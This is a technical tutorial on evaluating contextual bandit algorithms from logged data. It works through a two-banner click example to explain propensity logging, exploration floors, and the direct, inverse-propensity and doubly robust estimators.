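# Evaluating bandit algorithms when only the chosen action's outcome is observed

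## What a bandit log shows and what it leaves out

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the outcome of the chosen action. For example, a website shows each visitor one banner and records whether the visitor clicks, but nobody learns how the same visitor would have responded to a different banner. Similarly, doctors see how a patient fares on the drug they prescribed, but not how the patient would have fared on another. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the standard story, in which a gambler faces a machine with several arms, each with its own unknown payout. The gambler can learn about an arm only by pulling it, and every pull of a poor arm costs money.

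William R. Thompson proposed an algorithm for the bandit problem in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. Researchers largely ignored it for most of a century, but Microsoft, Google, Netflix and others have since used versions of it.

Anyone who runs such a system will eventually want to change how it chooses, and to know beforehand how well the new method would do. The log of past choices is the natural place to look, but it records outcomes only for the actions the old system chose, and the new one would choose differently.

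### Contexts, actions and value

In the version that Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) study in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, each round begins with a context, which is what the chooser knows about the case beforehand, such as a visitor's location or a patient's health. The chooser then picks an action from a given set and observes the reward for that action only. Contexts are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and the probability of each reward, given the context and action, stays the same over time.

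In a bandit problem, an action affects only its own case. As Seldin (2026) explains in the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treating one patient does not change the next, but repeated treatment changes the patient who receives it. Problems in which actions have such lasting effects are Markov decision processes, which require planning as well as learning.

Statisticians describe the unobserved outcomes using potential outcomes, where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome that would follow if case $t$ received action $a$. If the chooser takes action $a_t$, the log records only $Y_t(a_t)$, and the outcomes of the other actions stay unknown. This notation assumes that an outcome depends only on the action taken in that case. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider the assumption reasonable for a home page with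 a single recommendation slot. They warn that it may fail for feeds with several slots, or on social platforms where what one user gets can affect another.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of taking action $a$ in context $x$. The logging policy is the policy that collected the data, and the propensity is the probability it gave to the action taken. Because the logging policy may have been adapting as it collected the data, *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) defines the propensity given both the context and everything that had happened before.

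The value of a policy is the average outcome it would obtain if someone deployed it. For a policy that does not change over time,

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of cases with context $x$ and $\mu(x,a)$ is the average outcome of action $a$ in that context.

Suppose a site has two banners, A and B, and two kinds of visitor in equal numbers. These are the true click rates:

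| | New visitors (half) | Returning visitors (half) | All visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner A | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Banner B | 10% | 6% | 8% |

The last column applies the formula. Showing A to everyone has a value of 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%, and showing B to everyone also has a value of 8%. Showing B to new visitors and A to returning ones has a value of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 12% = 11%, the best available. The people who run the site do not have this table, so an evaluation has to recover at least part of it.

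Suppose the site has been showing A to a random 20% of new visitors and a random 80% of returning visitors, and B to everyone else. New visitors click at 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%, and returning visitors at 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6% = 10.8%. The logging policy's overall click rate is therefore 9.8%.

Much of the bandit literature reports regret instead of value. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) define regret as the expected total payoff of the best policy in some reference set, minus that of the policy under study. Regret therefore depends on the reference set. Over 10,000 visitors, the logging policy collects 980 clicks and the best rule collects 1,100. The logging policy's regret is 120 clicks if the set includes the best rule, but minus 180 if it holds only "always A" and "always B", the better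 of which collects 800. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that nobody can compute regret in a live deployment, because the value of the optimal policy is unknown. This makes value the more practical target.

### Fixed rules and learners

"Show A to returning visitors and B to new ones" is a fixed rule: it maps contexts to actions and does not change as data arrive. A learner does change its choices as outcomes come in. Its probability of taking an action depends on the current context and on the whole history $h_{t-1}$ of earlier contexts, actions and rewards, so its value needs a different definition:

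$$V_T = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $T$ is the horizon, the number of rounds the learner will run. The expectation averages over every possible history.

A learner's value is defined only for a fixed horizon $T$. For example, a learner might show A or B by coin flip to its first 1,000 visitors and then settle on whichever banner did better for each kind of visitor. It averages 8% during the coin-flip phase and, if it settles correctly, 11% afterwards. Its overall average is then 8% over 1,000 visitors, 9.5% over 2,000 and 10.7% over 10,000.

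Early luck can also affect which actions an algorithm chooses later. Russo and colleagues simulate a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimate so far, on three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. It starts with an estimate of 50% for each action. If it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice, that action's estimate rises above 50% while the other two stay at 50%, and the learner can keep taking the worst action indefinitely. Another run of the same algorithm in the same environment may settle on the best action. The reward from a single run is one draw from a distribution, and the algorithm's value is the mean of that distribution.

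Better learners explore on purpose. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. UCB (upper confidence bound) takes the action with the highest sum of its average reward and a margin that shrinks as that action is tried more often. Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each action from the current probability distribution for that rate and takes the action with the highest draw.

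In an example from Russo and colleagues, a learner has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes.

- Epsilon-greedy mostly takes the 600-success action, and its random trials go as often to the 400-success action, which is almost certainly inferior, as to the barely tested one.
- UCB1, the version Seldin analyses, uses the margin $\sqrt{3\ln t / 2N}$ for an action with $N$ trials by round $t$. The totals come to about 0.71, 0.51 and 1.91, so it takes the barely tested action.
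- Thompson sampling takes the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each one is the best.

Thompson sampling needs an explicit belief model, meaning the learner's assumptions about how outcomes depend on context and action, including a prior, which is the distribution it starts from. In *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, a tutorial for laboratory scientists, Reyes and Powell (2020) insist that a belief model is a probability distribution and not a point estimate, because experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty. For clicks, the usual choice is a beta distribution for each banner's click rate. A click adds one to the distribution's first parameter and a non-click adds one to the second. The learner updates only the distribution of the banner it displayed.

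A belief model is misspecified when it cannot represent the true relation between context, action and outcome, and more data does not fix this. Suppose the learner's model assumes that each banner has a single click rate, the same for every visitor. In the example, both of those rates are 8%, so the learner has no reason to prefer either banner. Its click rate stays at 8% however long it runs, although 11% is achievable.

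### Why a held-out test set does not work

The standard way to check a prediction model is to set some data aside, fit the model on the rest, and measure its average error on the data set aside. Seldin explains that because the held-out examples played no role in the fitting, they are interchangeable with new cases for evaluating the model, so the average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its error on new cases.

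The right answer to a held-out example does not depend on the model's prediction. If the task is to predict from homework grades whether a student will pass the exam, the record contains "passed" or "failed" whatever the model predicted, so we can use the same record to grade any model.

A bandit log records an outcome only for the action that was chosen. If the new rule would show B to a visitor who got A, the log has no outcome for B, so the rule can't be scored on that visit. Li and colleagues call such data "partial-label" and consider this the key difference between evaluating bandit algorithms and evaluating supervised learning. The problem is worse when the rule being evaluated learns as it runs, because the missing outcome would have affected its later choices, so one gap in the log leaves the rest of the run undetermined.

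### The average that misleads

The tempting repair is to use only the lines that do have an answer. To estimate the value of showing A to everyone, take the visitors who got A and average their clicks. With 10,000 visitors, and clicks falling exactly at their expected rates, the log looks like this:

| | Saw A | Clicked A | Saw B | Clicked B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New visitors | 1,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 400 |
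| Returning visitors | 4,000 | 480 | 1,000 | 60 |
| All | 5,000 | 520 (10.4%) | 5,000 | 460 (9.2%) |

The average click rate in the log is 10.4% for A and 9.2% for B, but each banner would get 8% if the site showed it to everyone. Someone reading the bottom row would conclude that A is the better banner and that switching to it entirely would raise the site's click rate from 9.8% to 10.4%, when the switch would lower it to 8%.

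Of the 5,000 visitors who saw A, 80% were returning visitors, who like A. A's average is therefore 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.4%, but estimating the value of showing A to everyone requires weights of one half each. B's average is also too high, because 80% of the visitors who saw it were new visitors, who like B. A larger log would not correct this error, since with ten million visitors A's average would still be 10.4%, with a very narrow confidence interval around it.

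The average over matching lines is sometimes correct. The best rule shows B to new visitors and A to returning ones. It matches the logged action on 8,000 lines, which contain 400 + 480 = 880 clicks, or 11%, the correct value. The average is correct here because the logging policy chose the rule's action 80% of the time in both groups. It becomes biased when the match rate differs between contexts that also differ in their outcomes.

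The same thing happens with real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reprints a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a less invasive procedure, in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who tend to do well with either treatment. Weighting the success rates for small and large stones by each group's share of all 700 patients gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other treatment, reversing the raw result.

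That correction works only if nothing except stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Variables that influence both are called confounders, and the main concern is the ones nobody recorded. Bottou and colleagues also studied ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where the second ad on a page was clicked 7.5% of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate and 6.2% when it had a low one. When they split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the pattern reversed in both halves, and they warn that unknown confounders could reverse it again.

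Random assignment removes this worry, because a random choice is independent of every confounder, recorded or not. In the banner log, the site picked the banner at random within each kind of visitor, with known probabilities. The 1,000 new visitors who saw A are therefore a fair sample of new visitors, and their 4% is an unbiased estimate. Only the mix of visitors who saw each banner is skewed, and the known propensities are enough to correct it. The log also has support for any rule about these two banners, meaning that the logging policy gave positive probability to every action the new rule may choose. If the site had never shown A to new visitors, we could not estimate the 4% from the log.

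There are four ways to deal with the outcomes missing from the log. Estimators reweight the logged outcomes, predict the missing ones, or do both. Replay feeds logged events to a learner and keeps only those where the learner picks the logged action. A simulator generates an outcome for any action, but it will overstate the learner's performance if it is built on the learner's own assumptions. A field experiment randomly assigns real visitors to the new policy or a control.

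## Deciding what to estimate and logging the data it needs

Evaluating a learner can mean estimating the value of the rule it ends with, the average reward it earns while learning, or its gain over the system that would otherwise run. An evaluator has to pick one of these before choosing an estimator, because they can lead to different conclusions and need different data.

### Three quantities that can disagree

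Suppose the learner flips a coin for its first 1,000 visitors and then settles on the better action. Suppose also that it would replace the current system, which gets 9.8%.

| | Over 2,000 visitors | Over 10,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the rule it ends with | 11% | 11% |
| Average reward while it runs | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Gain over the current system | −0.3 points | +0.9 points |

On a site that expects 2,000 visitors, the learner finds the best possible rule but still gets fewer clicks than the system it replaced. It needs 2,500 visitors to match that system's total.

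The quantity to estimate depends on whose outcomes matter. Gazi and colleagues point out that the reward collected during a trial reflects the welfare of its participants, while the quality of the final rule reflects the welfare of everyone who gets it later. These goals often call for opposite strategies. Assigning all 2,000 visitors by coin flip would yield only 8% but double the data for choosing the final rule.

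The final rule also varies from run to run. With 1,000 coin flips, chance leads this learner to settle on the wrong banner for one kind of visitor in about 1% of runs. In those runs, the final rule is worth 8%. Once a run has finished, its rule can be evaluated like any other fixed rule, but someone planning a run needs the average value of the final rule across all possible runs.

A learner's gain depends on the baseline it is compared with. Over 2,000 visitors, the learner does 0.3 points worse than the current system but 1.5 points better than showing A to everyone. The logging policy is the easiest baseline to use because the log's plain average outcome already estimates that policy's value.

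### What to log

Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, draw lessons from trials of three health apps whose learners adapted during the trial. They recommend logging every input, output, model state, update and source of randomness. For evaluation, each decision needs at least six things:

- the context, exactly as the policy saw it
- the set of actions available at that moment
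- the action taken
- the propensity, computed when the policy made the decision
- the outcome
- the version of the policy

HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, shows how the first item can go wrong. In one deployment, communication delays meant that recent step counts had not arrived when the learner had to decide whether to send a suggestion, so it used imputed counts instead. The system did not log the imputed counts, and the real counts later overwrote them, so nobody could reconstruct the parameters behind those decisions.

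HeartSteps also shows why the log should record which actions were available. If sensors suggest that the user is driving, the app must not send anything. *Did we personalize?* (2023), a later analysis of the trial, describes a marker for moments when sending nothing was the only ethical or feasible action. Without that marker, an analyst could mistake such a moment for one where the algorithm chose not to send, even though the propensity of sending nothing was 1. The log also lacks support for evaluating a rule that would send a suggestion at those moments.

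Outcomes other than the one the learner optimises are also worth recording. A company whose learner maximises immediate purchases often also wants to know the effect on long-term retention, as Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019) note in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*.

The version number matters because people change the code during a deployment. The team behind MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, found a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. They fixed it mid-study and gave the corrected algorithm a new version number, so analysts can tell which code made each decision.

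### Why reconstructed propensities are weaker

Some learners, such as Thompson sampling, pick an action without computing its propensity (the probability of picking it), so the system has to work that out separately. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) approximates Thompson sampling with a set of models trained on resampled data. It uses the share of models that favour each action as that action's probability, whereas the usual approach is to follow one model chosen at random.

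If nobody stored the propensity, an analyst can sometimes recompute it exactly from the stored model state, context and code. The teams behind MiWaves and Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, recomputed the model parameters after every update and matched them to the deployment logs. A single missing input, such as the overwritten step counts, makes this impossible.

If the propensities weren't logged, they can be estimated from how often the log shows each action in each context. This can fail when the policy changed over time. Suppose 1,000 new visitors arrive in each of two weeks. In the first week the policy shows A to a random half of them, and 2% of those who see it click. In the second week it shows A to a random 10%, and 6% of those click. Showing A to everyone would have given an average click rate of about 4%. But pooling the two weeks gives A a propensity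 of 30%, and inverse propensity weighting with that number estimates the rate at 2.7%, because most of the visitors who saw A came in the first week.

The log contains 10 clicks on A from the first week and 6 from the second. Dividing each click by its true propensity and averaging over all 2,000 new visitors gives (10/0.5 + 6/0.1)/2,000 = 4%, the correct answer. An analyst without the version numbers sees that 600 of the 2,000 visitors got A, assumes a propensity of 0.3 throughout, and gets (16/0.3)/2,000 = 2.7%.

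However, Narita and colleagues prove that well-estimated propensities give a lower variance in large samples than the true ones, even when the true ones are known. Estimated propensities correct for chance differences between the intended and actual shares of actions. If 230 of 1,000 new visitors happen to see A when the expected number was 200, dividing by 0.23 instead of 0.2 accounts for the surplus. On advertising data from the Japanese company CyberAgent, estimated propensities produced narrower confidence intervals. The 10–15% improvement in click rate from choosing the best ad for each user was statistically significant only with estimated propensities.

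The proof requires that every action had a positive probability in every context and that the estimates converge to the truth. It also treats the batch, meaning the period in which one version of the policy ran, as part of the context. So it supports estimating propensities from a complete log, but not from an incomplete one. If the logging policy is unknown, *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) warns that standard estimators can lose their guarantees because they ignore the error in the estimated propensities. The paper's estimator converges to the right value if either the model of the logging policy or the reward model is correct.

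Stored propensities also help detect logging errors. If an action always had a positive probability, summing one over the propensity across the lines where the policy chose it should give roughly the total number of lines. In the banner log, the sum for A is 1,000/0.2 + 4,000/0.8 = 10,000, which matches the total. A large discrepancy suggests that the recorded propensities are wrong or that lines are missing.

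### How much randomness to keep

A propensity is only useful if it is above zero, and a learner left to itself tends to push the probabilities of apparently poor actions towards zero. An exploration floor stops this by guaranteeing each action a minimum probability. Suppose the site runs its best rule with a floor under the other banner, for 10,000 visitors:

| Floor | Click rate | Clicks given up | New visitors who see A | Their expected clicks |
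|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 10.94% | 6 | 50 | 2 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 60 | 500 | 20 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 8% | 300 | 2,500 | 100 |

A 1% floor loses only six clicks, but it leaves about two clicks to base the estimate on, each with a weight of 100. There is also a 13% chance that none of the 50 visitors clicks, which would make the estimate zero.

Douglas and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for when to give an action a small probability rather than none. Doing so is sure to reduce the error of an IPS estimate if $\pi(a \mid x) > 1/[\mu(a,x)(n\,p(x)+1)]$, where $n$ is the number of logged cases. In other words, the expected number of logged successes from that action in that context should be at least about one. For A and new visitors the threshold is 0.5%.

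The *Bake-off* shows what happens without a floor. Bietti and colleagues turned 525 classification datasets into bandit problems by treating the labels as actions and revealing only the chosen action's loss. They ran several learners, then used each learner's log to estimate the loss of a policy that picks among the $K$ actions uniformly at random. That policy's true loss on these datasets is exactly $1 - 1/K$, so they could measure each estimate's error.

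Logs from epsilon-greedy gave good estimates, particularly on datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Logs from three learners more efficient than epsilon-greedy gave biased estimates. Two of these, the greedy learner and an optimistic learner similar to UCB, choose their actions deterministically, apart from ties. The third, Cover-NU, randomises only among the actions favoured by a set of policies it maintains. Randomised logging is therefore not enough if it never tries the actions that the new policy would choose.

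The exploration that made epsilon-greedy's logs useful also lowered its performance. With one way of encoding the losses, the number of held-out datasets, out of 330, on which the optimistic learner did significantly better than epsilon-greedy exceeded the number on which it did significantly worse by 68. Bietti and colleagues conclude that uniform exploration usually hurts performance but may be crucial for later evaluation. They acknowledge that the uniform random policy is an extreme target, which they chose as a proxy for the ability to evaluate any policy. Their datasets were also stationary.

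Later work supports the need for a floor. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports a simulation that varied only $\varepsilon$ in a sharply concentrated logging policy with a floor of $\varepsilon/K$. As the floor became extremely small, every method tested for learning a rule from the log performed poorly, including those based on IPS, the direct method and DR.

Other recent evidence is less favourable to spreading the randomness evenly. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging is best in the worst case, when the designer knows nothing about the outcomes or the policy to be evaluated, but that situation is rare. In their simulation with 10,000 actions, the target policy chose among the ten best. A logging policy that randomised over the ten actions with the highest noisy estimates needed only 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 uniform ones. An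 epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 10% would give each of the 10,000 actions a probability of at least 0.001%, which is too low to be much use. With many actions, it makes more sense to concentrate the randomness on those a future rule might plausibly choose and accept that the log cannot evaluate the rest.

HeartSteps is an example of a floor in a deployed learner. Its second version decided five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion, using a form of Thompson sampling. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe how the team limited its probabilities:

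$$\phi(\pi) = \min(0.8,\ \max(\pi,\ 0.1)).$$

Whenever the user was available, the learner therefore sent a suggestion with probability at least 0.1 and sent nothing with probability at least 0.2. In an IPS estimate, each logged suggestion has a weight of at most 10, and each logged "send nothing" has a weight of at most 5.

Liao and colleagues set the limits because other researchers would want to analyse the data after the trial, and propensities near 0 or 1 make such analyses unstable. They also needed the learner to keep exploring, because the first HeartSteps trial had shown that the effect of suggestions faded over time. Gazi and colleagues report that the third version kept the same kind of limits. They think the limits probably reduced short-term reward but made the data more useful for designing the next deployment.

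### When the log is partly or wholly deterministic

Many systems always choose the action with the highest predicted outcome. In real-time ad auctions, for example, the highest bidder always wins. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that business or performance constraints often make randomising infeasible. Every propensity in such a log is 1, and reweighting cannot recover outcomes for actions that the system never took.

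Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, look for near-random variation at the boundaries between decisions. If a system offers a coupon to every customer who scores above a threshold, then customers just above and just below it are almost alike but get different treatment. The method has four steps:

1. For each logged case, take many random points within a small distance δ of its context and compute what the logging policy would have done at each. The share of points at which it picks action $a$ is the approximate propensity. It is 0 or 1 far from a boundary and somewhere in between near one.
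2. To compare action $a$ with a baseline action, keep the cases that received one of the two and had both within reach.
3. Regress the outcome on an indicator for action $a$ and on the approximate propensity. The coefficient on the indicator, $\hat\beta_a$, estimates how much better $a$ is than the baseline.
4. Start from the log's average outcome and adjust it for the cases that the new policy $\pi$ would treat differently from the logging policy $\pi_0$:

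$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Y_i + \sum_{a} \hat\beta_a\big(\pi(a \mid X_i) - \pi_0(a \mid X_i)\big)\Big].$$

The method requires that the analyst can run the logging policy on any context. It also assumes that average outcomes change smoothly near the boundaries and that a chain of shared boundaries links every action to the baseline. The most demanding assumption is that the difference between two actions is the same in every context. The banners violate it, since A beats B by 6 points for returning visitors and loses by 6 for new ones. If the assumption fails in a deterministic log, the estimate still describes the cases at the boundary, so the analyst can use it to judge whether moving the boundary slightly would help.

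In a simulation with a UCB-style logging policy, the method's typical error was about 0.06, against 0.34 for a direct method with a misspecified reward model. The simulated outcomes satisfied the constant-difference assumption by design, so this result shows how the method performs under favourable conditions. Another simulation had 50,000 cases, about 500 of which received a random action. Using only the random cases gave an error of 0.118, and adding the cases near the boundaries reduced it to about 0.113. Nearly all of the accuracy came from the random cases, which is a good reason to keep choosing actions at random in a small share of cases.

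The application came from Mercari, an online marketplace. Among recent sign-ups who had not yet bought anything, the company gave a coupon to the 80% with the highest predicted response. Customers selected for the coupon then spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending, which suggests that the policy favoured people who were unlikely to buy. Near the threshold, Narita and colleagues estimated that the coupon raised spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on δ. The lowest estimate had a standard error of 59 points, so it alone does not rule out zero effect.

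Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so offering more coupons is profitable if spending rises by more than ten times the cost of the points customers redeem. The estimated rise was between 80 and 134 times that cost, again with wide margins of error. This supports lowering the threshold a little, even without the constant-difference assumption, but it is much weaker evidence about customers far below the threshold.

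Other methods get variation from other sources. If a deterministic policy changed between versions, an analyst can treat the sequence of versions as one random policy, provided the cases and their outcomes did not change at the same time. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the natural randomness in which items users click. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains, which can also help with entirely new actions.

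A field experiment can measure the reward a learner earns and its gain over a baseline, and can test the final rule, whatever the log contains. These are the options without one:

| Kind of log | Value of a fixed rule, including a learner's final rule | Reward while learning | Gain over a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random policy, propensities stored, full support | IPS, DR or direct method | Replay or simulator | Estimate minus the log's average outcome; for another baseline, estimate both from the log |
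| Learner with an exploration floor, propensities stored | IPS or DR, with uncertainty estimates that allow for the learner's adaptation | Simulator, or replay that corrects for unequal propensities | As above, but the log's average describes one run of the learner |
| Random policy, propensities lost | IPS or DR with estimated propensities, if contexts and versions are complete | Simulator | As in the first row, with estimated propensities |
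| Small random slice, the rest deterministic | IPS or DR on the slice; the boundary method of Narita and colleagues adds cases | Replay on the slice, for a short horizon; simulator | Compare both policies on the slice |
| Wholly deterministic | Boundary method if differences are constant; direct method if its extrapolation is credible | Simulator that relies on the same extrapolation | Boundary method, most credibly for small shifts of the boundary |
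| No data on an action the new policy would take | Direct method or data from other domains, both relying on untested assumptions | Simulator with assumed outcomes | No estimate without such assumptions |

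## Estimating the value of a fixed rule from logged data

There are three basic ways to estimate the value of a fixed rule from logged data. The direct method predicts the missing outcomes, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) reweights the observed ones, and the doubly robust estimator (DR) does both. Self-normalised IPS, clipped IPS and SWITCH modify these methods to reduce their variance.

The rule "show A to everyone" is a good test case because its true value is 8%, but the visitors who saw A in the banner log clicked 10.4% of the time. Of the 5,000 new visitors in that log, 1,000 saw A and 40 of those clicked. Of the 5,000 returning visitors, 4,000 saw A and 480 of those clicked.

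In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of logged cases, $\pi$ is the new rule, $\pi_0$ is the logging policy and $\hat\mu(x,a)$ is the reward model's prediction. Each logged case has a weight

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the propensity of the logged action.

For the rule "show A to everyone", the weight is one over the propensity if the visitor saw A, and zero otherwise. Among visitors who saw A, the weight is 1/0.2 = 5 for new visitors and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for returning ones.

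### The direct method

The direct method fits a reward model to the log and averages its predictions for the actions the new rule would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a).$$

The direct method needs no propensities, but its reward model must be right, on average, about the actions the new rule would choose. Its bias is the average of the model's error $\hat\mu - \mu$ over those actions. Its variance is usually low because it uses no importance weights.

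Suppose the analyst's model uses one click rate per banner, ignoring visitor type. It predicts 10.4% for A, so the direct method estimates 10.4%. The prediction is 6.4 points too high for new visitors and 1.6 points too low for returning ones, an average of 2.4 points too high. The standard error is 0.43 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 9.6% to 11.2% and excludes the true value.

A model that included visitor type would predict 4% and 12%, and the direct method would give 8%. That fix is obvious with two kinds of visitor, but much less so with hundreds of variables. Dudík and colleagues also point out that the analyst typically fits the model without regard to the new rule, so it may be accurate for the cases the logging policy produced most often and poor for those needed to evaluate the new rule. In this example, 80% of the visitors who saw A were returning visitors.

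### Inverse propensity scoring

IPS leaves out the reward model and averages the weighted outcomes:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i.$$

In the banner log, each of the 40 clicks from new visitors counts as 5 and each of the 480 from returning visitors counts as 1.25. That makes 200 + 600 = 800 clicks among 10,000 visitors, or 8.0%.

The proof that IPS is unbiased takes one line. In context $x$, the logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and the average outcome is then $\mu(x,a)$. So

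$$\mathbb{E}[w\,r \mid x] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\mu(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a).$$

The propensities cancel, and averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi)$. The proof makes no assumption about how outcomes depend on context, but it needs the true propensities and support. If the logging policy never took an action that the new rule would take, that action's term is missing from the first sum, and the estimate leaves out its clicks.

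Wrong propensities bias the estimate. If the site had recorded 0.25 for new visitors instead of 0.2, each of their clicks would count as 4 and IPS would give 7.6%.

### The doubly robust estimator

DR starts from the direct method and uses the weighted outcomes to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

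With the model that ignores visitor type, the first part of the DR estimate is 10.4%. For the correction, the model predicts 104 clicks from the 1,000 new visitors who saw A, 64 more than the 40 observed, and 416 from the 4,000 returning visitors who saw A, 64 fewer than the 480 observed. Without weights, these errors cancel because the model's prediction is just the average click rate. With weights, new visitors contribute −64 × 5 = −320 clicks and returning visitors contribute 64 × 1.25 = 80. The correction is therefore −240 clicks in 10,000 visitors, or −2.4 percentage points, and the DR estimate is 10.4% − 2.4% = 8.0%.

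The same argument as for IPS shows that a wrong model does no harm to the average. With true propensities and support, the expected correction in context $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(r - \hat\mu(x,a)) \mid x\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\big(\mu(x,a) - \hat\mu(x,a)\big).$$

Adding the first part, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\hat\mu(x,a)$, cancels $\hat\mu$ and leaves $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\mu(x,a)$. This holds for any model fixed without using the cases being scored.

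DR is called "doubly robust" because a correct model also makes up for wrong propensities. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average, over the new rule's actions, of $(1-\varrho)(\hat\mu-\mu)$, where $\varrho$ is the true propensity divided by the one the analyst used, so the bias is zero if either factor is zero. If both the model and the propensities are wrong, DR can be worse than IPS. With the recorded propensity of 0.25, the crude model gives a DR estimate of 8.64%, 0.64 points too high, whereas IPS was 0.4 points too low. Using no model is better here because the model's error for new visitors, 6.4 points, is larger than their actual click rate of 4%.

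For a rule that always picks one action per context and a log with known propensities, Dudík and colleagues split the variance of DR into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}_x[\mu] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_0}\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\right]\right).$$

Each term refers to the action the rule would take, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that action's outcome in a given context. The terms measure differences between contexts, noise in the outcomes and errors in the model. IPS is DR with a model that always predicts zero, so the IPS variance has $\mu^2$ in place of $(\hat\mu-\mu)^2$.

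In the banner log, the three parts for IPS are 0.0016, 0.162 and 0.005. Even a perfect reward model would remove only the last part, reducing the standard error from 0.41 to 0.40 points, because clicks are rare and mostly unpredictable. The crude model slightly increases the last part, to 0.008.

Reward models are more useful when outcomes are less noisy. Dudík and colleagues turned nine classification datasets into bandit problems with randomly chosen actions, repeated this 500 times, and compared the estimates with the true error rate. IPS and DR were unbiased, and DR had the smaller typical error. The direct method, whose linear model fitted the losses badly, had a much larger bias.

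The direct method can also underestimate a rule's value. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulates people with two characteristics and two possible actions, where the second action helps more the higher a person's first characteristic is. The reward model leaves out that interaction. The rule takes the second action whenever the two characteristics add up to more than zero, and its true value is about 2.28. Over 20 runs of 1,000 cases each, the direct method's estimate was on average 0.072 too low, and DR's was 0.002 too high. The direct method's estimate was probably too low because the model assumes that everyone benefits equally from the second action, while the rule tends to give it to those who benefit most.

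In the banner log, a model with a similar omission overestimated the value by 2.4 points. The error for a fixed rule can therefore have either sign, so knowing that a model is too simple is not enough to determine which way to adjust the estimate. When Rawat's model included the interaction, the direct method was slightly more accurate than DR, with a typical error of 0.056 against 0.065.

DR can have large errors even when it is unbiased. In another of Rawat's simulations, each person faced 16 linked decisions, so the weights multiplied. With a correct model and wrong propensities, DR had no detectable bias, but its typical error was 6.4, compared with 0.2 for the direct method using the same model.

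### Large weights and effective sample size

A propensity of 0.01 gives a weight of 100. If the site logged 10,000 visitors using its best rule with a 1% floor on each action's probability, 1% of new visitors and 99% of returning ones would see A. Only about two new visitors would click on A, and each click would add 100/10,000, or one percentage point, to the estimated value of showing A to everyone. The standard error of IPS would rise from 0.41 to 1.43 points, and the site would need about twelve times as many visitors to regain the earlier precision.

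The effective sample size summarises how unequal the weights are:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

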